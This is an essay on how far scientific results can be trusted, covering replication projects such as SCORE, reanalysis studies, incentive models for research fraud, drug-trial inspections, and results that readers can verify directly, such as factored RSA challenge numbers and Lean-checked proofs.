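The replication's result is significant and in the right direction, so it succeeds by the usual criterion. It also succeeds by a second criterion, that the pooled result of the two studies is significant. But the replication's 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true values that fit its data reasonably well, runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. The original estimate of 0.25 lies outside that range, so the replication fails by a third criterion. There seems to be an effect, but it is smaller than the original estimate.

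Pooling the original and replication results gave the highest replication rate in SCORE, 74.8 per cent. This criterion is generous because the original results, which were all positive, are part of the pooled result. The lowest rate, 28.6 per cent, came from checking whether the original estimate fell inside the replication's confidence interval. That test is strict because it treats the original estimate as exact and can count a replication as a failure for finding a stronger effect. Some criteria could not be applied to every paper, which adds to the spread in rates.

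The blog post *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026) objects that only one of these approaches is coherent. Tyner and colleagues reply, in effect, that researchers have not agreed on which is best. The right choice depends partly on what the reader needs to know. Someone who wants to know whether a teaching method works at all can look at significance and direction, but a school deciding whether it is worth the money also needs to know how well it works.

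### Testing the same data again

Two companion studies went back to the original data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to obtain the data behind 600 papers and succeeded for only 24 per cent. Data were available for 54 per cent of papers in political science, 39 per cent in economics and 3 per cent in education.

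For 143 papers, analysts could try to reproduce the reported result using the same data and analysis. According to the Center for Open Science, they reproduced 54 per cent precisely and 74 per cent at least approximately, which generally meant within 15 per cent of the original numbers. These figures rose to 77 and 91 per cent when authors had shared both data and code, but were only 11 and 38 per cent when analysts had to rebuild the data from public sources such as a census. Many of these failures may therefore reflect incomplete descriptions of the method, not wrong results. AI agents can do some of this work, and *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) used one to rerun authors' code from two business journals.

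The other companion study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who chose their own methods. Only 34 per cent of their analyses gave nearly the same result as the original, or 57 per cent when the allowed difference was four times as wide. Their conclusions more often agreed with the original. The analysts reached the same conclusion in 74 per cent of cases, found no effect or could not tell in 24 per cent, and found the opposite in 2 per cent. They had no stake in the answer, so much of the variation must come from honest differences in judgement.

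Even good data sharing does not remove the need to collect new data. The Center for Open Science reports that the programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper whose numbers can be reproduced may still fail to replicate.

### Earlier projects and other fields

SCORE's results resemble those of earlier projects. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 psychology studies. *Exploring the multiverse of analysis options for the alcohol Stroop* puts the success rate at 36 per cent, while The New York Times (2026) gives 39 per cent, the share that the replicators themselves judged successful. The newspaper also describes a project that repeated 50 cancer biology experiments on animals and human cells and found that fewer than half held up.

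Much less is known about other sciences. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* examined 49 papers on large projects of this kind. Of these, 67 per cent were in the social sciences, 20 per cent in health and life sciences and 12 per cent in physical sciences.

*Reflections on Conducting a Large Replication Project in Sports and Exercise Science* describes 25 replications by teams in ten countries, of which 56 per cent matched the original study on whether the result was significant. In Brazil, 56 laboratories repeated biomedical experiments that measured cell survival, gene activity or rodent anxiety, aiming to have three laboratories repeat each experiment independently. For the 45 experiments with usable replications, replication succeeded in between 20 and 44 per cent, depending on the criterion.

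The Brazilian project also shows how hard it is to repeat an experiment well. A committee that did not know the results excluded 53 of the 143 completed replications, mostly because the laboratories had departed from the plan, used too small a sample or counted their samples incorrectly. The organisers later found mistakes in their compiled data and revised the figures for 26 replications. The measurements also varied more than in the original studies, which left many replications with less statistical power than planned. So the low success rate partly reflects problems with the replications.

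### Why honest results fail to replicate

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 50 per cent power, so they detect 50 of the true effects. They use the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so 5 per cent of the 900 false hypotheses, or 45, appear true by chance. If the scientists report every positive result and describe all their work truthfully, they will publish 50 true findings and 45 false ones.

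Suppose that other teams try to replicate all 95 findings with nearly perfect power. They will confirm almost all of the 50 true findings and perhaps one of the false ones, a success rate of about 54 per cent. The closeness to SCORE's 55.1 per cent is a coincidence, because the starting numbers are convenient guesses, but the example shows that about half of published findings could fail to replicate without any dishonesty.

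Small samples make this worse. With 20 per cent power, the scientists would find only 20 true effects, alongside the same 45 false ones. Small studies also exaggerate the true effects they find. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 206 people can reach significance only if it finds a correlation of about 0.14 or more. These exaggerated effects will then shrink on replication, even though nobody inflated them deliberately.

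This exaggeration can also mislead people planning a replication, who often use the original effect to decide how many participants they need. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) shows that replications planned this way will have less power than intended on average, even if the original estimates are unbiased. An overestimate makes the replication too small and can greatly reduce its power. An underestimate makes it larger than necessary, but the added power doesn't make up for that loss because power cannot rise above 100 per cent.

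Journals and authors also favour positive results. If readers saw all 1,000 results in the example, they would know that most of the hypotheses had failed and treat the 95 successes with caution. But in a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6 per cent of the claims were statistically significant. Each author may report a positive result honestly while the literature as a whole is misleading, because the negative results were not published.

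Researchers can also analyse the same data in several ways. If a team measures five unrelated outcomes and its treatment affects none of them, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If every team in the example did this and reported whichever outcome looked significant, they would publish about 204 false findings instead of 45. Hiding the other four outcomes is a questionable research practice. But a team may also choose one analysis after seeing the data and sincerely believe it was the obvious choice all along.

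Finally, the original study and the replication may both be right even when their results differ. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to test political behaviour. Someone repeating it today, perhaps in another country, would have to choose between Obama, the current president and the participants' own leader, and the results might depend on that choice. Results on insect behaviour can also vary between laboratories. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* reports on three experiments that several laboratories ran to a common design. The individual laboratories' results matched the overall result on significance in 10 of 12 cases, but on both significance and effect size in only 7.

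A field should not necessarily aim for a replication rate near 100 per cent. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that the best rate depends partly on the stage of research. In its example, scientists test 1,000 hypotheses. If 500 were true, they would publish 250 true findings and only 25 false ones. They could get this result by testing only hypotheses they already expected to be true, but they would make fewer surprising discoveries. A low rate does more harm when doctors or governments act on results that nobody has repeated.

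### Why replication is poor at detecting fraud

A failed replication is weak evidence of fraud because honest results fail so often. Suppose two in every 100 papers are fabricated and both fail to replicate. At roughly SCORE's success rate, 50 of the 100 will fail, and 48 of those will not be fabricated. A failed replication therefore raises the chance that a paper was fabricated only from 2 per cent to 4 per cent.

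Even that assumes that fabricated claims are always false. Someone who invents data has good reason to choose a conclusion that experts already find plausible, and such conclusions are often true. If the drug in the invented heart trial works, an honest second team will confirm the first team's result even if the first team never treated a patient. Suppose one of the two fabricated papers has a true conclusion and replicates. Then one of the 50 failures, or 2 per cent, is a fabrication, the same share as among all papers, so a failed replication would give no evidence of whether the authors were honest.

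A long series of failed replications of one author's work would be more suspicious. If honest results replicate half the time, ten results from an honest author would all fail only about once in a thousand times. But this assumes the results are independent, and an honest researcher who relies on one faulty instrument or mistaken theory could easily be wrong ten times. Other teams would also have to repeat ten of the same person's studies, which rarely happens. This helps explain why insiders, rather than failed replications, exposed most known frauds.

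Reanalysing the original data doesn't reliably detect fabrication, because carefully invented data would also pass SCORE's reproducibility test. A fabricator could also withhold the data without standing out, because many honest researchers don't share theirs either. Miske and colleagues could not get data for three-quarters of papers.

Replication is more useful for correcting a claim than for judging its author, so a fabricator whose result fails to replicate may keep their job and continue publishing. Replication can also miss errors. As Tyner and colleagues point out, two studies that use the same faulty measure can agree and both be wrong.

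### How often anyone tries

Few papers mainly repeat someone else's study. The 100 psychology journals with the highest impact published 84,834 articles between 2010 and 2021, and only 169 of them (0.2 per cent) had direct replication as a main contribution. Other counts are much higher. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* examined 1,224 psychology articles from before 2012 and found that nearly 20 per cent described some form of replication. Database searches miss over 80 per cent of such articles because the word "replication" often appears only in the full text.

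The two figures count different things. The higher one includes articles that repeated an earlier method on the way to something new, and some of these probably retested their authors' own findings, so they are not independent verification. Neither figure gives the share of original findings that anyone has retested. *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature* checked for this directly and found that later papers had tried to replicate at least part of 8 of 259 biomedical articles (3.1 per cent).

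Important results get more attention, but many still have no published attempt at replication. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* cites a study by Niven and colleagues of 158 intensive-care practices that had been tested in trials in prominent medical journals. They found a later attempt to reproduce the result for only 66 of these practices, or 42 per cent, and more than half of the attempts disagreed with the original.

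Scientists repeat one another's work more often than journals show. *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, a survey of 452 professors, found that 60 per cent of those in the United States and 53 per cent of those in India had tried to replicate someone else's study. Of those who had tried, only 34 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in India reported clear success. Researchers often try to replicate a result before building on it, which serves as a check, but other people may never hear what they found. IFP, an American think tank, points out that students and junior researchers who cannot repeat a famous result often assume they made a mistake and move on. Another laboratory may then waste time on the same result.

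Publishing a replication can also be hard. The New York Times reports that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell repeated a study and could not match its results, but a journal rejected her paper for lack of novelty. The US National Institutes of Health plans to fund replications of key ideas and to start a journal for them. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, calls the plans "painfully naïve". He doubts that universities will reward replication in hiring and promotion just because there are more places to publish it.

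Even a published replication failure has only a modest effect on how often people cite the original paper. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that publication of the failure was associated with an average 14 per cent fall in citations over 14 years, and that the fall grew with time.

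Papers that failed to replicate may have been cited much more than others even before the replications. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* describes a study in which papers that failed to replicate received an average of 16 more citations a year than papers that succeeded. The gap remained after the replications were published, and only 12 per cent of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure. A lack of expert judgement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two groups of human forecasters in SCORE correctly predicted whether a claim would replicate about three-quarters of the time. Surprising results may attract citations whether or not people expect them to hold up.

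## How much of science's reliability can checking explain?

Reviewers miss most of the errors that experimenters plant in manuscripts to test peer review, few papers have a published replication, and journals retract only a minority of fabricated work. Yet most published results seem to be honest reports. A small model shows how both can be true.

Let h be the share of submitted results that researchers report honestly, and let v be the share of the dishonest ones that checks stop, before or after publication. If all the honest results get through, the dishonest share of what science accepts is

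(1 − h)(1 − v) / [h + (1 − h)(1 − v)].

Suppose researchers submit 1,000 results, 980 of them honest, and checks catch 30 per cent of the dishonest ones. Checks then catch six of the 20 dishonest results, and the other 14 make up 1.4 per cent of the 994 that remain. If only 500 are honest, the same checks catch 150 dishonest results and miss 350, so 41 per cent of what remains is dishonest. To bring that share down to 1.4 per cent, checks would have to catch about 493 of the 500, or 98.6 per cent.

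| Honest share of submissions | Dishonest share accepted, no checks | If checks stop 30% | If checks stop 90% | Share checks must stop to reach 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% | 7.2% | 1.1% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 9.1% | 98.6% |

These inputs are illustrative. The 30 per cent figure is generous, since it is the top of the likely range for the share of fabricated papers that journals eventually retract. The model also leaves out honest error, so an honest result in it may still be false, and it leaves out the wrongful rejection of honest results. If the checks in the first example also turned away 30 per cent of the honest results, 686 honest and 14 dishonest ones would remain, and the dishonest share would be 2 per cent, the same as without any checks.

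In the table, honesty matters far more than checking, assuming that researchers would be just as honest if nobody checked them. Abolishing checks raises the dishonest share from 1.4 to 2 per cent, while a fall in honesty from 98 to 50 per cent raises it to 41 per cent. But Merton thought researchers were honest largely because others could check them. If he was right, abolishing checks would also lower h.

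### When cheating pays

A researcher who cares only about their career will cheat when the gain exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss. The gain can be large because universities compare scientists by how many papers they publish and where, and Social Science Space (2016) points out that such measures are easy to exploit. Suppose a fabricated paper is worth one unit to its author and exposure would mean a loss of 20. Cheating then benefits the author on average if the chance of exposure is below 5 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the loss must exceed 100 units to deter cheating.

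Weak checks can therefore deter fraud if the penalties are heavy, but exposure does not always bring a penalty. Slate (2015) describes RECORD 4, a trial of the anti-clotting drug rivaroxaban. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed 16 of the trial's sites, through its own inspections or outside audits. It found falsified data at a site in Colorado, and staff at a site in Mexico had systematically discarded medical records. The data from eight of the 16 sites were unusable, and the FDA declared the whole study unreliable. Yet the results remained in *The Lancet*, and nothing in the medical literature indicated a problem. According to *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the agency had no complete public list of its most serious inspection findings, and readers could get details only through freedom of information requests.

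Older figures from the US National Academies support the same conclusion. Between March 1989 and March 1991, the government office that handled allegations of misconduct in health research examined 174 case files and found evidence of misconduct in fewer than 20. Many of the other allegations may have been mistaken, so this doesn't show that guilty people escaped. But the figures would have done little to deter a researcher who was considering cheating.

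Exposure may also come too late to deter fraud. Zollman (2019), in *The Scientific Ponzi Scheme*, imagines a scientist who could alter the data behind a dull result to make it exciting. The altered paper would earn three times as much credit, but in each period the fraud has a 25 per cent chance of being discovered, after which the paper counts against her. Suppose the honest paper earns one unit of credit a year, and the altered one earns three until discovery and loses one a year afterwards. The altered paper's expected credit is 3 in the first year, 2 in the second and 1.25 in the third, and its total doesn't fall behind the honest paper's until the seventh. A scientist with a long view would be honest, but one whose job is up for review in five years might not be.

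Cheating can become more attractive over a career, because credit brings grants and better jobs, which lead to more papers. In Zollman's model, a fabricator can use the credit from one fraud to produce others before anyone discovers the first, so a career of fraud can benefit the fabricator even when a single fraud would not.

Zollman's example is Brian Wansink, a Cornell researcher on eating habits whose work had over 28,000 citations. In a 2016 blog post, he praised a graduate student for searching the data of a failed study until something significant turned up. Critics then went through his other papers. Cornell concluded that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, and he resigned. Zollman grants that nobody can say how much of the misconduct was deliberate, but he thinks it might have continued undetected for years without the blog post.

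A severe enough penalty would make even a career of fraud not worthwhile. Zollman doubts that this would work well in practice, because fraud is hard to tell from error, and a scientist might not publish a failed replication that could end a friend's career. Harsher penalties could therefore make fraud less likely to be exposed.

*Cumulative advantage and the incentive to commit fraud in science* adds that competition for jobs can favour cheats even if cheating does not help candidates on average. Suppose 90 honest candidates have records worth 6 points each. They compete with ten fabricators, five with records worth 10 points and five who have been exposed and have 0. The fabricators average only 5 points, but if there are ten jobs and they go to the candidates with the best records, the five successful fabricators take half of them.

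People disagree about how strongly rewards drive fraud in practice. The research-methods blog Data Colada is unpersuaded by the evidence and would rather have journals require authors to post their data and materials.

### Honesty as a bargain

Miller and Freiman summarise a more hopeful account of self-interest, which Michel Blais gave in 1987. Blais treated the exchange of results between researchers as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

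Suppose two researchers exchange results every month. If both are truthful, each gains 3 points. If only one lies, the liar gains 5 and the other nothing, and if both lie, each gains 1. In a single exchange, it is always better to lie. But over many exchanges a researcher can play "tit for tat", starting out truthful and then doing whatever the other did last time. Over ten months with such a colleague, a constant liar gains 14 points, 5 in the first month and 1 in each later month, while a truthful researcher gains 30.

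Blais argued that this simple strategy is stable and may explain how scientists can cooperate. But it requires the colleague to notice the lie. If the colleague has only a 10 per cent chance each month of noticing, and lies in return from then on, the liar can expect about 36 points over ten months, and lying is advantageous. With a 30 per cent chance, the liar can expect only 23. Hardwig's reply, that penalties for fraud are often absent or ineffective, is therefore serious. Miller and Freiman also report Karen Frost-Arnold's objection that some researchers trust their colleagues even when they deal with each other only once, cannot tell when a colleague has deceived them, or are too junior to retaliate.

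Frost-Arnold finds evidence of other motives among the geneticists who bred fruit flies in the early twentieth century. The leading laboratories sent flies to small teaching colleges that could offer little in return, and replaced them each autumn because the colleges' flies died over the summer. Curt Stern once asked a colleague whether he could trust Gert Bonnier with flies, as Bonnier had previously failed to say what he was doing with someone else's. The colleague replied that Bonnier had since worked in Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory and must have learned the etiquette there, but did not mention what Bonnier stood to lose.

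These laboratories may have benefited from a reputation for generosity, and sharing flies is not the same as reporting results truthfully. Still, the geneticists judged one another partly by character, and they seem to have been right often enough to keep exchanging flies.

### A community without scruples

*Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2015) models what would happen if authors and checkers acted only from self-interest. An author chooses between careful and careless work. A colleague decides whether to check it, which takes effort and brings a reward only if she finds a flaw. If every author were careful, nobody would check, because there would be no flaws to find. Authors could then safely be careless, which would make checking worthwhile again. In the resulting equilibrium, some authors are careless and colleagues check some of the papers, unless checking takes so much effort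 that nobody ever does it.

For example, suppose careless work saves an author 2 units of effort but leaves half of the papers written that way flawed. A publication is worth 20 units to its author unless someone finds a flaw in it. Checking a paper takes 1 unit of effort, and finding a flaw earns the checker 5 units. Colleagues will then check 20 per cent of papers, because at that rate the author's expected loss from carelessness (0.2 × 0.5 × 20) equals the 2 units saved. Authors will be careless in 40 per cent of papers, because at that rate the expected reward for checking (0.4 × 0.5 × 5) equals the 1 unit of effort it takes.

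In this model, making publications less valuable doesn't improve the work. If a publication is worth 10 units instead of 20, authors are still careless 40 per cent of the time, although colleagues check twice as many papers and so find more of the flaws. Halving the effort needed to check a paper does halve the share of careless papers. Kiri and colleagues also find that when there are many potential checkers, each may leave the work to someone else, and that scientists who frequently deal with one another may tacitly agree not to check. A lack of reported flaws in a field may therefore mean that nobody is looking for them.

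Their model concerns carelessness. *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia, 2011), an earlier paper by two of the same three researchers, reaches a similar result for fraud. In its model, there is always some chance that a paper is fraudulent. Policing alone cannot make everyone honest, because if everyone were honest, there would be no reason to police.

Fabrication also saves far more work than carelessness does. If the work saved is worth half as much as the publication, and an author who fails a check loses only that publication, colleagues would have to test half of all papers to deter fabrication. In one sample of biomedical articles, later papers had tried to replicate about 3 per cent. So if fear keeps most authors honest, they must fear losing much more than one paper, such as their careers.

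Trying to avoid the problem by choosing scientists who care about truth instead of credit could backfire, as *On Fraud* (Bright, 2016) shows. Suppose economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, and the next paper will settle what the field believes. Its author's data show no increase, but she suspects that this result is a fluke and that a higher minimum wage does increase unemployment. If she only wants credit for being on the winning side, she has no reason to risk fraud, because the field will accept whichever answer she reports. But if she wants her colleagues to believe the truth, she has a reason to falsify her data.

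Bright calls this a noble lie. His example is seventeenth- and eighteenth-century atlas makers, who openly drew idealised specimens instead of the ones in front of them, so that readers would not mistake an oddity for a typical feature. His model doesn't show how common noble lies are, and scientists in the model don't tell them if they are fully confident in their own results. But readers need an author to be honest about her own data, and the model shows that neither ambition nor a love of truth guarantees that.

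### What happens when inspectors come

The models show that fear could keep some researchers honest, but they don't show how many it does. The most dramatic evidence comes from China, where on 22 July 2015 the drug regulator told the companies behind 1,622 pending drug applications to examine their own clinical trials. A company that found a problem could withdraw its application. If a company went ahead and inspectors found that its data were not authentic, the regulator would refuse all its applications for three years. Chen, Chen and Chen (2021) report in *The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion of the clinical...* that more than 80 per cent of the sponsors withdrew before large-scale inspections began.

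A believable threat clearly changed what companies were willing to submit. Chen and colleagues suggest that companies may have lacked confidence in the quality of their trials or wanted to avoid a greater risk, so 80 per cent of the applications did not necessarily rest on fraud. The regulator had not yet published detailed inspection standards, so even an honest company with untidy records had reason to withdraw. The regulator also wanted to clear a backlog of applications, which peaked at 22,000 that September, according to *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*.

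The threat also changed how companies ran later trials. Chen and colleagues compared contracts for lung cancer trials at three hospitals from the three years before and after the announcement. Average fees for Chinese sponsors rose by 86 per cent, mostly because the sponsors began paying for coordinators to help doctors with routine trial work. Company monitors spent 15 to 20 per cent more time at each hospital, where they compared trial records with the hospital's own files. Chen and colleagues say quality improved, but they measured costs rather than the accuracy of the data. *Quality problems of clinical trials in China* still describes problems with patient consent, data recording and the handling of side effects.

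The American inspection programme, run by the FDA, is older and dates from the late 1970s, according to the National Academies. McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025), in *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, examined 2,836 routine inspections from 2017 to 2023. Only nine, or 0.3 per cent, led to official action. Inspectors cited violations in 23.5 per cent of inspections in 2017 and 10.4 per cent in 2023.

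Both figures are what we would expect if inspections deter misconduct. But McGuire and colleagues, who work for the FDA, think the decline probably has several causes, including electronic records that help staff catch mistakes early. The FDA normally announces routine visits in advance, and the study left out inspections prompted by complaints, which lead to most of the official actions. The study also had no comparison group of trials that nobody expected to be inspected. Carlisle found fatal flaws far more often, but he used a different standard and his sample included suspect trials.

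Close monitoring may also do harm. Rolin reports Frost-Arnold's argument that some scientists see being monitored as a sign of disrespect and stop trying to live up to expectations. Even a small effect of this kind could outweigh the benefit of a check. If a new check stopped 50 per cent of dishonest results instead of 30 per cent, but lowered the honest share of submissions from 98 to 97 per cent, the dishonest share of accepted results would rise slightly, from 1.4 to 1.5 per cent.

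### Results that others build on

Scientists also test results without setting out to do so. A chemist who uses a published reaction to make a new compound soon finds out if the reaction doesn't work. The philosopher Jonathan Adler called this implicit replication and argued that it makes fraud very likely to be discovered over time, provided the result is part of a larger research project. Frost-Arnold illustrates it with the fruit flies. A cross-bred fly could carry an extra mutation that its breeder had missed, and the more laboratories used the same flies, the more likely someone was to notice it.

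This kind of checking takes little extra effort, because the people doing it wanted to use the result anyway. It also tends to reach the claims that matter most. Kiri and colleagues mention cold fusion and polywater, two claims that scientists discarded entirely after further research. They also point to a study of immunology in which the papers that later authors criticised tended to be highly cited.

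Checking by use should work best in fields where a wrong result makes the next step visibly fail, such as synthetic chemistry, laboratory genetics and software. It works badly where an effect is small and users can't see what would have happened without it. Suppose 10 per cent of heart patients have another attack within two years, and a fabricated trial claims that a drug reduces this to 7 per cent. A doctor who prescribes the useless drug to 100 patients will see seven or fewer attacks about one time in five by chance. Even if she sees ten, she will have no good reason to blame the trial. Thousands of doctors can therefore use a false result without testing it.

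A failed experiment can be ambiguous too, because a new experiment depends on many earlier results and on the researcher's skill. And if a fabricated claim happens to be true, later experiments that rely on it will not expose the fabrication.

Results that nobody builds on escape this kind of checking. Desmond's *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust* considers how a scientist who wanted only credit would exploit this. His best option is to make an important claim that will hold up. If he doesn't have one, he can make an important claim that is hard to test, for instance by leaving out an assumption it depends on, or publish something so minor that nobody will bother to test it.

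Desmond concludes that in a community of such scientists, one could trust only claims that are both important and clearly testable. Real scientists trust one another much more widely when they collaborate and review papers, and he argues that the pursuit of credit cannot justify this trust. His argument doesn't prove that the wider trust is deserved, but it does show that greater rewards for replication would leave many claims unprotected.

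In medicine, a minor result can do harm even if it attracts little notice. A small trial can enter a meta-analysis and influence treatment although nobody has ever tested its findings by using them.

### Where honesty broke down

Places where honesty seems to have failed serve as rough natural experiments, since nobody can run a controlled experiment that makes some researchers dishonest. If ordinary checks were enough to keep science reliable, the results published in those places should be about as sound as results elsewhere.

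Among animal studies of brain haemorrhage, retraction reduced the share of articles with suspicious images only from 40 to 38 per cent. Not every suspicious image results from dishonesty, but the figures are close to what the model predicts for low honesty and weak checks. Paper-mill articles and the trials that Carlisle judged fatally flawed suggest much the same, since many of them passed ordinary peer review.

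These cases are not a fair sample. We know about them because somebody eventually investigated, and a field where checks had prevented widespread fraud would not be among them. Fields with many dishonest papers may also have poorly trained researchers and careless journals, which would make checks less effective than usual.

Checking can also increase when honesty fails, although the model treats the two as independent. Carlisle's journal began asking for patient data because he worried about false data, and the Chinese regulator began mass inspections partly to crack down on fraud. Stronger checks can make up for some dishonesty, but inspecting hospital records is expensive, as the rise in Chinese trial fees suggests.

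### Honest results that are wrong

Even complete honesty would leave many unreliable findings. About 45 per cent of the claims tested in the SCORE project failed to replicate. If 14 of 1,000 accepted results are dishonest and the honest ones fail at the SCORE rate, about 440 honest results would fail to replicate. Many of the claims that failed may be true but exaggerated, and fields that SCORE didn't test may do better. But even at a tenth of that failure rate, honest failures would outnumber dishonest results by about three to one.

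Honesty does not remove these errors, but it makes them easier to correct through checking. Researchers who repeat a study need a truthful description of how the first team did it, and those who reanalyse the data can find a mistake in the code only if the data are real.

This is one reason reliability cannot be divided into percentages due to honesty and checking. Checks directly remove at most perhaps a third of fabricated results, so fabrication is rare in the literature mainly because researchers seldom submit it. Fear of exposure must explain part of that restraint, since Chinese companies withdrew their applications as soon as inspection became likely. Fear probably does not explain all of it, because the risk of exposure is usually low, penalties are uncertain, and many researchers could cheat in ways that nobody would test.

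No study has measured how much checking and honesty each contribute to science's reliability. A journal could start by warning a random half of its authors, before they submit, that it may inspect their original records, and then examining the records of both groups. If fabrication were much rarer among the warned authors, that would considerably support Merton's explanation.

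## Which results can be accepted without trusting their author?

An author's conscience and fear of exposure matter only where the author could get away with a false report. For some results the author could not, because the result gives readers everything they need to test it. Other results describe a past event, and readers have only the records that somebody kept. Most research lies between these extremes.

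### Answers that anyone can test

RSA encryption uses a large number made by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number on the list with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second record in 16 days. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or what 30 graphics processors could do in a year, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

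*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives a 270-digit challenge number and its two 135-digit factors. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as the challenge number does.

The multiplication would give the same result even if Weis were a habitual liar, but it confirms only the factors, not his account of how he found them. Earlier that month Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had posted a 130-digit number that he said divides RSA-260, another number on the list. Hall explains in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that one division was enough to confirm this. Lu also said that he had used only "good old paper and pencil". Hall calls that claim dubious, and reports conflicted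 over whether Cognition's AI system had helped.

A counterexample can be almost as easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture implied that such a map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

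In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with the AI system Claude Fable. Terence Tao gives it in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The counterexample is a map that turns three numbers x, y and z into three others, the last of which is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2) this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The result is also 0 for (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The other two outputs also match for all three inputs, so the map sends three different points to the same point.

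The determinant must also be constant, and it always equals −2. Tao counts 1,299 coefficients that have to be zero for this, so nobody was likely to find the map by brute force, but he calls the verification extremely quick. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the example with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

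### How a computer checks a proof

A single example can refute a general claim but cannot establish one. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. This conjecture from the 1970s concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the sums are longer but still differ only in their signs. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinant, and the proofs show that no fast method built from additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

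*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the bounds. In Anthropic's version, the number of operations for a table with n rows must grow at least as fast as e^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c. Any fixed power n^k equals e^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. Someone has to check the argument to confirm this, because there are infinitely many methods and nobody could try them all.

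Both companies supplied their proofs in Lean, a language that makes every step of a proof explicit enough for a program to check. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. For example, to prove that n + 2 is even whenever n is even, the author starts from the definition of even, n = 2k. Adding 2 to both sides gives n + 2 = 2k + 2. A rule of arithmetic turns the right-hand side into 2(k + 1), which is even by definition. The kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the rules. If the author had written 2(k + 2) instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof, whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

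Aaronson considers these Lean proofs certified well beyond what a journal would normally demand. People can therefore accept a theorem before anyone has read its proof. About two days after the VP ≠ VNP proofs came out, no mathematician had yet checked Anthropic's in full by hand, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released with a Lean version on 6 October, is a more extreme case. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is intractable in general. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", according to her husband (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). If a human had submitted such a paper, a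 journal would probably have returned it unread.

### What a person still has to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the formal statement may not mean what people think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for whole numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip is fairly harmless because no proof of a false statement will pass, but a slip that makes a hard statement easy is more dangerous.

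Such slips have happened with real problems. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, reports an audit of Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 formal statements, many of them open conjectures. One problem, by Paul Erdős, concerns the smallest triangle among a set of points. The formal version allowed negative areas and triangles with two identical corners, whose area is zero, so a proof of it would not have answered Erdős's question. In a conjecture about the four-dimensional sphere, the formal version left out a standard condition that excludes certain pathological spaces. Someone then wrote a Lean proof that the formal version was false. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the proof refuted only the misstated version of the conjecture.

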